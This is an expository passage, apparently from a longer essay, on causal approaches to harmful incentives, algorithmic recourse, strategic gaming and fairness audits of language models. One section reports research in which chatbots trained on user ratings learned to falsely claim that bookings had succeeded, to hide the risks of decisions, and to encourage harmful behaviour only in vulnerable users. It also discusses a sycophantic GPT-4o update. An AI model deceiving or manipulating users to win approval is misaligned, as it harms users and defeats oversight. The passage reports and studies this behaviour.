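3. They estimate the values that the delicate variables would take under the default.
4. They simulate the action under consideration, but use those default values wherever the delicate variables affect anything else.
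5. They train the system to maximise the resulting reward.

If a is the action, a₀ the default and M the delicate variable, the system maximises E[U(a, M(a₀))]. This has the same form as E[Y(1, M(0))] in mediation analysis, so the system maximises the natural direct effect of its action. If designers cannot simulate a default policy, they can use a rule for how the variable normally develops, or hold it at its present value.

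Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the agent's calculation instead holds the person's position fixed, it treats the short path as blocked even after a push, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent recalculates from the new position and takes the short path.

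They also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed each user the same topics more often.

The method therefore removes the incentive but not the side effects. It is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Neighbourhoods in the feedback example are not stable. The lender's model already has no incentive to worsen them, so a path-specific objective would leave the gap growing by 10% a year.

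The method also depends on the causal graph. If designers treat political beliefs as delicate but leave out the user's mood, the system may still gain by making users angry. When a system acts repeatedly, experiments alone generally cannot identify the path-specific effects, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions like those behind natural effects. Farquhar and colleagues add that beliefs are hard to observe and deciding which variables are delicate is partly an ethical choice.

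### Training on users' approval

Developers can train chatbots on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up. A response can earn a good rating by being helpful, but also by changing what the user believes or does. The user's beliefs and actions are then mediators, and the chatbot can get better ratings by controlling them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained a small language model, which already had safety training, on the users' ratings. In one task, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the tool's output, and they rated the model badly if it admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

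In another task, users asked for advice on decisions such as whether to try smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

They then tested what happens when only a few users reward harmful answers. In therapy-like conversations, 2% of users had descriptions that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage such behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice. Using gullibility as a feature did harm because it accurately predicted which answers would earn approval.

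Standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often missed the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing in safety data did not help much, even at 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

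None of this involved real users. The nearest real case is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

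Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users looked good. Such trials measure things like ratings and usage, so this one partly relied on the same signal as the training and couldn't establish whether users were right to like the model.

Other evidence connects sycophancy to training on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism in which people's comparisons favour agreement, a reward model learns to score agreement highly, and further training strengthens the tendency to agree. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 language models in which preference training increased sycophancy. But it notes mixed evidence about models before such training, so preference training may strengthen a tendency that sometimes already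 exists.

A chatbot can be sycophantic without controlling a mediator. If people simply like agreement, a reward model may use it as a spurious cue for quality, as it can with length, and the chatbot gets its reward without changing the user. By contrast, the false booking gets a good rating only if the user believes the lie.

Asking for the rating after the user has tried to use the ticket would make that lie much less rewarding. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Delaying the rating would help less in the therapy-like conversations, because if a chatbot has made someone more dependent on it, their later ratings will reflect that dependence.

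## Advice to rejected applicants: gaming and real improvement

People also change in response to models. An applicant rejected by a lender usually wants to know how to get approved next time. *Recourse* means the actions a person rejected by a model could take to get a favourable decision. Some of these actions make the applicant more likely to repay, while others improve only the score.

### Three versions of recourse

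The simplest version finds the nearest input that the model would accept. If x stands for the applicant's features, the problem is to

minimise distance(x′, x), subject to the model accepting x′

The solution describes a similar person who would have got the loan, but it doesn't show how to become that person. The nearest accepted applicant might be ten years younger or of another race.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) replaces distance with cost and allows only feasible changes. If δ is the change, the problem becomes

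minimise cost(δ), subject to δ being feasible and the model accepting x + δ

This rules out advice to become younger, but the remaining advice can still be wasteful, because the method assumes that changing one feature leaves the others as they were. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves the loan if the salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The applicant could qualify by raising the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But if people who want to buy a home save 30% of their salary, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the balance also rises, to $28,000.

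Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest *intervention*, counting its downstream effects. For this applicant, the calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the applicant's noise term. 30% of the present salary is $22,500, so the other $2,500 in the bank must come from something else.
2. Set the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance. 30% of the new salary is $25,500, and adding the same $2,500 gives $28,000.

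The salary plus five times the balance is now exactly $225,000. Relative to the range of its feature, this change is about half as large as adding $5,000 to the balance.

Advice can also fail if it ignores downstream effects. A model might predict a better rice yield for a higher field at the same temperature, but higher fields are colder, so moving to one might not change the prediction. One way to advise applicants is to find the nearest input that the model accepts and recommend changing only the features that differ. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, this is guaranteed to work only if those features affect no others.

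They also compared the methods on German credit data, for 50 people whom a model had rejected. Following the older advice took 39% more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. In one case, the older advice for a 32-year-old man was to wait six years, and the new advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. The new method picks the intervention that takes the least effort, so its advice can never take more effort than the older advice if the causal equations are right. The comparison assumed they were, although they were only straight lines fitted to the data.

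### Acceptance and improvement

All three versions aim to change the model's decision. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) distinguish *acceptance*, a favourable decision, from *improvement*, a favourable change in the real outcome. *Gaming* is acceptance without improvement.

The lender without addresses makes gaming easy, because its model uses shopping habits to make up for the missing neighbourhood data.

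| Action | Effect on score | Effect on true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the shopping score (D) by one unit | −2.57 | 0 |
| Save one more unit (S) | −2.86 | −2 |
| Reduce neighbourhood disadvantage (Z) by one unit | 0 | −3 |

The average applicant from group 1, with a score of 20.7 and an expected risk of 22, could reach the cut-off of 20 by lowering D by 0.28 units, but the risk would stay at 22. Saving 0.25 units more would also bring the score to the cut-off, but would lower the risk only to 21.5. Savings do reduce default, but by less than the model predicts.

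Moving to an area with 0.67 points less disadvantage would lower the risk to 20, but the score would stay at 20.7 and the lender would still refuse the loan.

Whether an applicant changes their shopping or their savings depends on how much effort each takes. If effort rises in proportion to the change, shopping is the easier way to lower the score whenever a unit of change in shopping takes less than 90% as much effort as a unit of change in savings. For most people, changing supermarkets is probably much easier than saving.

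Gaming can correct a mistake. The model also gives 20.7 to the group 1 applicant whose neighbourhood is typical of group 0 and whose expected risk is only 16. If that applicant changes supermarkets, the lender approves a loan that it should have approved.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Research on *strategic classification* studies people who adapt to a model to get a better decision. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) distinguishes it from recourse by timing. In strategic classification, people change their features before the decision, and the developer adjusts the model to limit gaming. Recourse begins after a rejection, with advice to the applicant.

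Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, describe a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing builds skill, the company gets better engineers. If skilled people merely tend to contribute more, it gets only more contributions. They define the improvement that a model f brings about as

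I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the real outcome, with higher values better. The model encourages improvement if I(f) is positive.

A model can encourage real improvement even if the features it uses do not cause the outcome. An exam score does not cause skill, yet an employer that hires on exam scores will encourage people to study if studying is easier than cheating. The incentive depends on what people can easily change as well as on the causal graph.

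Miller and colleagues then prove that a general method for designing good incentives could also be used to discover causes. Suppose two variables are directly related, but nobody knows which one affects the other. The proof works as follows:

1. Treat the second variable as the outcome to improve.
2. Assume that people can change the first variable for free, but that changing anything else costs too much.
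3. Ask the method for a model that encourages improvement.
4. If it finds one, the first variable affects the second. If it reports that none exists, the arrow runs the other way.

Repeating this for every pair of directly related variables gives the direction of every arrow. Ordinary records are generally not enough to determine these directions, so the method must get causal knowledge from elsewhere. The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause would raise the average of the effect.

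Without addresses, the lender cannot tell from its records that saving reduces default and changing supermarkets does not, because both predict default. It could still learn this from an experiment, or it might reward savings and be right by luck, so the theorem does not rule out good incentives.

### Advice that aims at improvement

König and colleagues simulate a hospital that tries to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Its model uses vaccination and symptoms, and admits everyone without symptoms. The easiest change to recommend to a rejected visitor is therefore to suppress the symptoms, for instance with cough drops. This doesn't treat the infection, and the model's accuracy for people who follow the advice falls from about 95% to about 5%. If the hospital then retrains the model on old and new data together, the new model rejects unvaccinated visitors whatever their symptoms,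 so the advice stops working for them.

*Improvement-focused recourse* instead looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), the person's present features) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the favourable outcome and γ is a chosen level of confidence. Only actions on causes of the outcome can raise this probability, so the method never recommends cough drops.

The individual version of the method needs the full structural causal model. Another version needs only the causal graph, provided there are no hidden common causes. It estimates the action's average effect among people who match the applicant on every feature the action does not affect.

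Improvement does not guarantee acceptance, because the model may fail to recognise it. König and colleagues prove that if the model's average prediction after the action equals the true probability of improvement, then

probability of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

where t is the model's cut-off. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of people who follow the advice are accepted. An accurate model meets this condition for the group version if there are no hidden common causes and the new features resemble those in its training data. The individual version needs a special predictor that also takes the person's earlier features into account.

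The lender without addresses could not offer this guarantee, because group is a hidden common cause of savings and default. As a result, the lender's model overestimates how much savings affect default.

König and colleagues tested the method on four simulated datasets. The table gives the results for the individual versions, at 95% confidence where the method allows a confidence level. "Refits" are other models trained on the same original data.

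| Dataset | Improved: nearest input | Improved: cheapest intervention | Improved: improvement-focused | Accepted by refits, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | 41% | 49% | 95% | 60%, 67%, 99% |
| One feature is an effect | 17% | 23% | 96% | 67%, 73%, 98% |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 98% | 76%, 66%, 98% |
| Covid | 0% | 0% | 95% | 100%, 99%, 95% |

For programming skill, the first two methods recommended that applicants polish their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which the researchers rated about 100 times as demanding as the easiest intervention.

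The method had the true causal equations in the simulations, so the results show what it can achieve with perfect knowledge. Its advantage when models are refitted is also less general than König and colleagues suggest. The advantage does not appear in the Covid data, where the refitted models evidently relied on the same symptoms and could be gamed in the same way.

### Removing the feature or restricting the advice

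A lender can discourage gaming by removing the features that people can game. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, 2021) prefer to keep those features and restrict the advice. In their example, a car insurer's model gives minivans lower risk scores because defensive drivers tend to buy them. The insurer can still use this feature to predict accidents, but it should not recommend buying a minivan, because that would not make anyone a better driver.

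They give no figures for the accuracy at stake, but the lending example does. The errors below are average squared errors in predicted risk, excluding unavoidable error.

| Policy | Excess error | Effect on score of one more unit of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep shopping habits, and nobody games them | 12.9 | −2.86 |
| Keep shopping habits, and everyone brings D to 0 | 17.8 | −2.86 |
| Remove shopping habits and refit | 15.8 | −3.5 |
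| Remove shopping habits and give savings their true effect | 18 | −2 |
| Record addresses and refit | 0 | −2 |

Restricting the advice does not reduce the model's accuracy as long as applicants do not find out some other way that the model uses shopping habits. If they all do, the model becomes less accurate than one that never used the feature. The secret may also be hard to keep, especially if the lender has to explain its refusals.

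Removing shopping habits stops that form of gaming but exaggerates the reward for saving even more. Correcting that exaggeration too raises the error to 18.

Recording addresses solves both problems, because the full-records model rewards each action according to its true effect. König and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure causes where they can. For this lender, however, that means scoring people on neighbourhood, and people who object to passing on the effects of segregation would reject that.

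Restricted advice also hides part of the model from the people it affects. König and colleagues distinguish recourse from contesting a decision, and recommend giving a fuller explanation of the model to anyone who asks. The applicant with a risk of 16 needs that explanation because advice to save more, though sound, would not reveal that the lender had overestimated the risk.

### When many applicants respond

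If enough people follow the advice, the lender may have to retrain its model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) combines recourse with performative prediction. In its model, each person takes the action that best balances a higher score against the effort required, and a causal graph determines how this changes their other features and their true outcome. The lender retrains on the results, people respond to the new model, and the cycle repeats. A model is *stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

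They prove that retraining settles on a stable model if people's responses are weak enough. They tested this on a partly simulated loan dataset and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. When responses were strong, full retraining never settled on the loan data, but on the Taiwan data it settled within a few rounds at every strength tested. Smaller, gradual updates moved steadily towards a stable model on both datasets. The condition in their proof is too cautious to be useful here, because it guarantees success only for responses many millions of times weaker than some that worked in practice.

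Models that accounted for people's responses had lower errors than a model that ignored them, and the advantage grew as the responses became stronger. This is weak evidence about real borrowers, because the researchers assumed the causal graph and, for the Taiwan data, replaced the recorded defaults with another model's predictions. They conclude that their approach reduces the incentive to game, but report no direct measure of gaming.

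Another problem is that everyone in this setup takes the same action. If every applicant in the lending example lowered D by half a unit, the retrained formula would have the same weights as before. Only its constant would change, rising by 1.29 points to cancel the drop in scores. The applicants would gain nothing from changing their habits, and the incentive to game would remain the same. Avasarala and colleagues use formulas without an adjustable constant, so at least part of the benefit they found may come from changes in the weights that make up for the missing constant.

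Real improvement can also go unrewarded if loans are scarce. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulate applicants who compete for a limited number of places. An applicant might spend a year raising a credit score by the recommended 50 points and still be rejected, because others have improved too and strong new applicants have arrived. In the simulations, advice was reliable over time under only a small set of the conditions they tried. A lender could avoid this problem by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. But if the advice was to game the model, the lender would be promising to approve loans it had reason to think were bad.

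### When the equations are unknown

All causal advice relies on equations that nobody knows exactly. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that even unlimited data would not remove this problem. They construct two causal models that make the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different predictions about what would happen to a particular person.

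Both models have three features, and a hidden number U that is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K:

- X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal chance.
- X₂ equals X₁ or 0 with equal chance.
- If X₁ and X₂ differ, X₃ equals X₂ when U = 0, and X₁ otherwise.
- If X₁ and X₂ are equal, X₃ is U in the first model and K − U in the second.

U and K − U have the same distribution, so no trial can distinguish the models. For a person with X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 0, both models imply that U is 0. If the person sets X₁ to 0, the first two features become equal, and X₃ stays 0 in the first model but becomes K in the second. If the lender requires a high X₃, advising this change works only in the second model.

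In general, recourse can be guaranteed only if the true equations are known or the action affects no other feature. As with cross-world independence in mediation analysis, nobody can observe the same person both with and without the action.

Karimi and colleagues respond by looking for actions that have a high probability of success. One of their methods averages over many possible equations, assuming that the noise is additive and follows a bell curve. Another assumes nothing about the form of the equations and estimates the average effect among similar people. Both select the easiest action whose expected score clears the cut-off by a safety margin, which grows with the uncertainty of the prediction. Both still require the correct causal graph and no hidden common causes.

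They tested the methods on simulated loan applicants, whose true equations they knew:

| How the method handles the equations | Success, logistic regression | Success, random forest | Cost, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits one set of straight lines | 19% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Fits one set of flexible curves | 41% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Averages over many possible curves | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Uses average effects among similar people | 94% | 100% | 23.7 |

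For the logistic regression, advice based on a single best guess at the equations usually failed. More reliable methods required more demanding actions from applicants, especially the method based on similar people. The difference was much smaller for the random forest, which combines many decision trees. Success here means only that the model accepts the applicant, so a reliable method can still recommend gaming.

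### Mediators that people cannot reasonably change

Even with the right equations, someone has to decide which changes to ask of an applicant. Karimi and colleagues distinguish among features that nobody can change, such as race, features that change only when other features change, such as a credit score, and features that people can act on directly, such as a bank balance.

Neighbourhood does not fit easily into this scheme. A lender might class it as something to act on because a family can move, but moving may mean higher rent, a longer journey to work and less help from relatives, and a landlord who discriminates can make it impossible. A method that measures the burden of moving only by the size of the change in Z would not account for any of this.

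If the lender with full records never advises moving, applicants must make up for their neighbourhood with savings. To get a score of 20, someone in an area with Z = 0 needs savings of 5, while someone in an area with Z = 2 needs savings of 8. The advice to save is causally correct, since savings do reduce default, but residents of the disadvantaged area must save three units more for the same loan. The burden on them is greater still if disadvantage also makes saving harder, as in the three-path version of the example.

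Some of the best ways to reduce the risk are outside any applicant's control. A city could improve the area or enforce the law against landlords who discriminate, but a search over one person's possible actions will never find either. An applicant who can neither move nor save enough may find it more useful to learn that the neighbourhood added 6 points to the score, because they can contest that.

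## Testing from outside how language models use group-linked information

If a lender's model is a formula with one weight per feature, the lender can tell an applicant that neighbourhood added 6 points to the score. But organisations also assess applicants and patients with language models, which have no single weight for neighbourhood. An auditor can still measure how much a language model relies on neighbourhood by changing the address in an application and comparing the answers.

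The usual audit changes a name or an address and records whether the decision changes. A changed decision shows that the model uses the information, but not whether the evidence supports that use. In the lending example, changing an applicant's neighbourhood from Z = 0 to Z = 2 raises the full-records score by 6 points. The expected risk also rises by 6 points, so the evidence supports the change. A model that raised the score by 12 points would be raising it too much, and a model that raised it by 6 in a city where neighbourhood had no bearing on default would have no evidence for the increase. All three models might switch from approving the applicant to refusing, and the audit would record the same result for each.

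### Reliance compared with the evidence

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, therefore compared models' reliance on proxies with an explicit standard. They used simulated patients, so they knew exactly what each field predicted. In the main version, the audit works as follows:

1. The researchers generate patients with eight task fields, which always affect true risk, and four proxies, which differ between two hidden groups. They decide whether the proxies affect risk too.
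2. The model reads eighty example patients with their risk scores, then two new patients, and chooses which of the two should have priority.
3. The researchers give one of the new patients the proxy values that this patient would have in one group, then those they would have in the other. Everything else stays the same.
4. They compare how often the model chooses that patient in the two cases.

Reliance is the difference in percentage points, averaged over 99 pairs of patients and both orders of presentation. The prompts never mention the groups, so reliance is a path-specific effect of group through the proxies.

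Wu and Xiao apply the same changes to two reference standards. The *full-information reference* ranks patients by the true equation for risk. The *reference learner* is a Bayesian linear regression that starts by assuming every weight is probably small. It learns from the same eighty examples as the language model, so it shows what that limited evidence supports.

The two standards can give different results. For the lender without addresses, the full-information reference would give shopping habits no weight, because they do not affect default. A learner with unlimited data on savings and shopping habits would give them a weight of 2.57, the same as the lender does. So the lender relies too much on shopping habits by the first standard, but the right amount by the second. The difference matters less in the simulation, where the models' inputs include every field that affects risk.

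When the proxies predicted nothing, the reference learner's average reliance was zero. The language models' reliance was 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more predictive in four steps, until they accounted for about a third of the variation in risk. The learner's reliance rose from 0 to 23 points, but the models' reliance barely changed. If a model adjusted as much as the learner, plotting its reliance against the learner's would give a slope of 1. The pooled slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05. GPT's answers varied more between runs, and its slope was 0.28 in a repeated measurement.

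DeepSeek's reliance on the proxies was 24 points when they were worthless and 21 points when the learner's reliance was 23. An audit that recorded only effect size would show nearly the same result in both cases, although the first is almost entirely unsupported and the second is about right.

The reference learner knows in advance that risk is a linear function of the fields and how large the noise is, while the models have to infer both from a list of numbers. This advantage could explain why the models' choices are less accurate, but not why they lean consistently towards one group. In a smaller test with Sonnet, reliance on the proxy fell to exactly zero when the prompt stated the weights. Sonnet can therefore ignore a proxy when given the weights, but it does not learn to do so from examples.

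### Ordered labels and hospital records

How the fields are displayed seems to be part of the explanation. The proxies in the simulation have higher values in one group, so a model that treats any high value as a sign of greater need will favour that group. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four ranges and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information, and the proxies predicted nothing in either.

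| | Reliance, ordered labels | Reliance, arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Reference learner | −5.1 | −5.1 |

All four models relied more on the ordered labels, although the difference for DeepSeek could be due to chance. Qwen was allowed some reasoning before it answered in this test, and it still showed the largest difference. The learner's −5.1 comes from accidental patterns in the eighty examples.

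Many real fields have this form, including income bands, credit tiers and area deprivation scores. If the lender gave a language model the neighbourhood score Z as a number, the model might rely on it partly because the number was high. Replacing the numbers with arbitrary codes is an easy way to test this.

Field names also matter. When prompts contained no examples, giving the proxies neighbourhood and occupation names instead of biomarker names lowered reliance on them by 7 to 21 points, depending on the model. One new name was "community health index", and a high value suggests less need, so the models may simply have responded to the name's meaning. They may also have learned in training to be careful with social characteristics. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

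Measuring accuracy would not have revealed any of this. In one comparison, Sonnet ranked 27.3% of pairs wrongly with one set of examples and 25.8% with another, but its reliance was +10.1 points with the first set and −8.1 points with the second.

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real hospital records of diabetes patients. The model chose which of two discharged patients to call first, and the researchers changed the insurance type and admission source to values typical of the other racial group. Neither field affected the risk rule, which they had fitted to thirty-day readmissions using only clinical fields. The average choice moved by 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the reference learner. This is consistent with the explanation about order, since these categories have no order. However, the change of group left both fields unchanged in about two-thirds of the pairs. In the remaining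 pairs, the effect was still only 0.5 points.

A second test showed that Sonnet could respond strongly to insurance. The researchers changed the insurance from a private insurer to Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and added a weight for public insurance or self-payment to the risk rule. The full-information reference moved by 10.4 points and Sonnet by 40.3. The small average effect in the first test therefore did not guarantee that Sonnet would use insurance in proportion to the evidence.

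This kind of audit tests whether a model's reliance on a field matches how well the field predicts the outcome. Wu and Xiao leave open whether using the field is fair or lawful. The lender with full records would pass the audit even if its use of neighbourhood were unfair or unlawful.

### Separating qualifications from names and addresses

A gap between men and women that arises from work experience is easier to defend than one that arises from first names. An employer could not tell where a gap comes from using a single figure for reliance on all group-linked fields. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) try to separate the two sources.

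Researchers generated 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They started from US census survey records of employed people, estimated each person's years of experience from another survey, and added first names typical of the person's gender and age and surnames typical of their race. The résumés therefore keep realistic links between gender, race and qualifications, which are lost in audits that attach random names to fixed résumés.

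Four models scored the résumés as text and four scored them as images, with and without a photograph (Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did both). Scores ran from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues then divided the effect of gender or race on the score into three parts:

- an effect through qualifications, meaning education and years of experience
- an effect through demographic signals, meaning name and state of residence
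- a direct effect, meaning whatever remains

With five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models for each format, there were 120 cases. Yu and colleagues report five patterns, which can overlap:

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé has no photograph and does not state gender or race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel, leaving no clear total effect | 6 of 120 |
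| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through demographic signals only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and demographic signals | 53 of 120 |

Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

The first pattern is puzzling because the true direct effect should be zero. A model reading a text résumé can infer gender only from demographic signals such as the name, and from education, experience and state, all of which the analysis counts as mediators. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer gender or race from things like the name and act on the inference, but that effect would pass through the name and so belong with the demographic signals.

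The likely cause is a simplification in the analysis. To make the estimates more stable, Yu and colleagues replaced each first name with a broad category, such as typically male, typically female or neutral, and each state with one of four regions. But the models were given the full names, and two names in the same category can differ in how masculine they seem. Any effect of that difference would appear in the results as a direct effect. Also, few men have typically female names, so the data contain little evidence about how their résumés would score.

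The figures for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scoring accountants' text résumés fit this explanation. The direct effect favours men by 5.3 points, demographic signals favour women by 6.2, and qualifications favour men by 2.0. If the direct effect comes from names, the first two figures largely cancel, leaving about 1 point in women's favour. The same explanation could partly account for the pattern of cancelling effects.

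The sorting of variables is also debatable. Education is a mediator, like department choice at Berkeley, and someone who thinks that women or minorities had worse access to it might not accept it as a resolving variable. State of residence hardly predicts gender, and an employer might have a practical reason to prefer local applicants. States are also far larger than the neighbourhoods involved in redlining, so the results are weak evidence about zip codes. Yu and colleagues accept that the variables could be sorted differently.

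The counts also ignore the size of effects. The table includes any effect whose confidence interval excludes zero, and with thousands of résumés per occupation, very small effects can qualify. For example, on a 100-point scale, one model's scores for accountants differed by 0.24 points through qualifications and by 0.23 points in the opposite direction through demographic signals, and this counts as an effect through both.

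### Why audits that swap names disagree

Swapping names holds qualifications fixed, which avoids most of these problems but measures less of the gap between groups. When GPT-4o-mini rated accountants in PopResume, men scored 1.2 points higher overall. Qualifications favoured men by 1.6 points, so everything else favoured women by 0.4. A name swap could detect only that 0.4-point difference.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call applicants for a first interview. For each model they used 24,024 pairs of applications to real job postings, differing only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with large US employers had found a 1.6-point gap in the same direction. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up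 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that later training to align models with human values reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so their comparison between model generations depends heavily on it.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using names that signalled six combinations of race and gender. Across 7,909 decisions, the only consistent differences between groups were in hiring. These were small, at 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated calls on the same profile, and profiles with names signalling White men scored lowest each time. The study is about *agents*, systems that act instead of only answering, but each test was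 a single call to a model and no tools ran.

An early draft of the study reported a much larger disparity because of a statistical mistake. It divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores by the difference between two repeated calls, which gave about 2.4. But six random draws tend to spread out more than two. For a bell curve, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six draws and 1.13 for two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if the model ignored names.

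These two audits agree fairly well on recent models, at least in hiring. But both use names, which signal more than race. When Morla and colleagues asked models what the names suggested, the models' impressions of social class closely followed their impressions of race, so a model that favours one set of names could be responding to either. Results based on addresses are harder still to interpret, because an address also carries real information about local jobs and credit.

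Changing how a prompt signals the user's group can reverse the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. They chose questions whose correct answer did not depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race and gender through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and also used dialect to signal race.

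At least two cues gave clear differences in opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, for both race and gender. An auditor using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure disagreement more than error, since the majority may be wrong. The changes in the models' answers also depended more on the type of cue than on the group. They correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same type of cue, but at only 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group.

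The models often did not recognise the cue as intended. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified users with typically Black first names as Black in at most 36% of cases, compared with 99% when users stated their race. Morla and colleagues found that models recognised race from names almost perfectly, perhaps because the names included surnames. GPT-5.2 suggested asking for a salary about $1,200 higher when it guessed that the user was Black rather than White, but the race that the cue was meant to signal made no clear difference.

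A cue can also change a model's answers without the model guessing the user's race. OLMo 2 never identified users as Black from African American dialect, but its answers varied more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It may have been responding to grammar or informality. Such a model could still disadvantage Black users, but the dialect would not be a proxy for race in the sense Prince and Schwarcz require.

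### When the auditor has to guess people's race

Auditors need to know applicants' race to measure gaps among real applicants, though not to swap cues. Where lenders and insurers cannot record race, auditors often infer it from names and addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, whose voter register includes self-reported race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same zip code.

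| How the gap was measured | Black–White gap in monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 |
| Self-reported gaps, averaged within inferred groups | $1.71 |
| Inferred race | $3.42 |

The middle row shows the effect of mixing the groups. About 74% of the people the method labelled Black had reported being Black, as had 11% of those it labelled White. Each inferred group is therefore a mixture, so its average moves towards the other group's.

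The measured gap still grew because the errors depended on where people lived. The method uses local racial composition, so it tends to label Black residents of mostly White areas as White, and White residents of mostly Black areas as Black. Premiums also depend on the area, so the inferred label picks up part of the area's effect on premiums.

The same thing can happen in the lending example. Suppose an auditor who knows everyone's address assigns people to group 1 if Z is above 1. With normally distributed noise, the auditor's assignments are right for 84% of people.

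| | True gap in scores | Gap with random errors at the same rate | Gap the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender with full records | 8 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| Lender without addresses | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The audit slightly overstates the gap for the lender that uses neighbourhood and understates it by almost a third for the one that does not. No single adjustment would correct both figures, so an auditor needs to know whether the model uses the same information as the method that infers race.

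### Stated reasons as evidence

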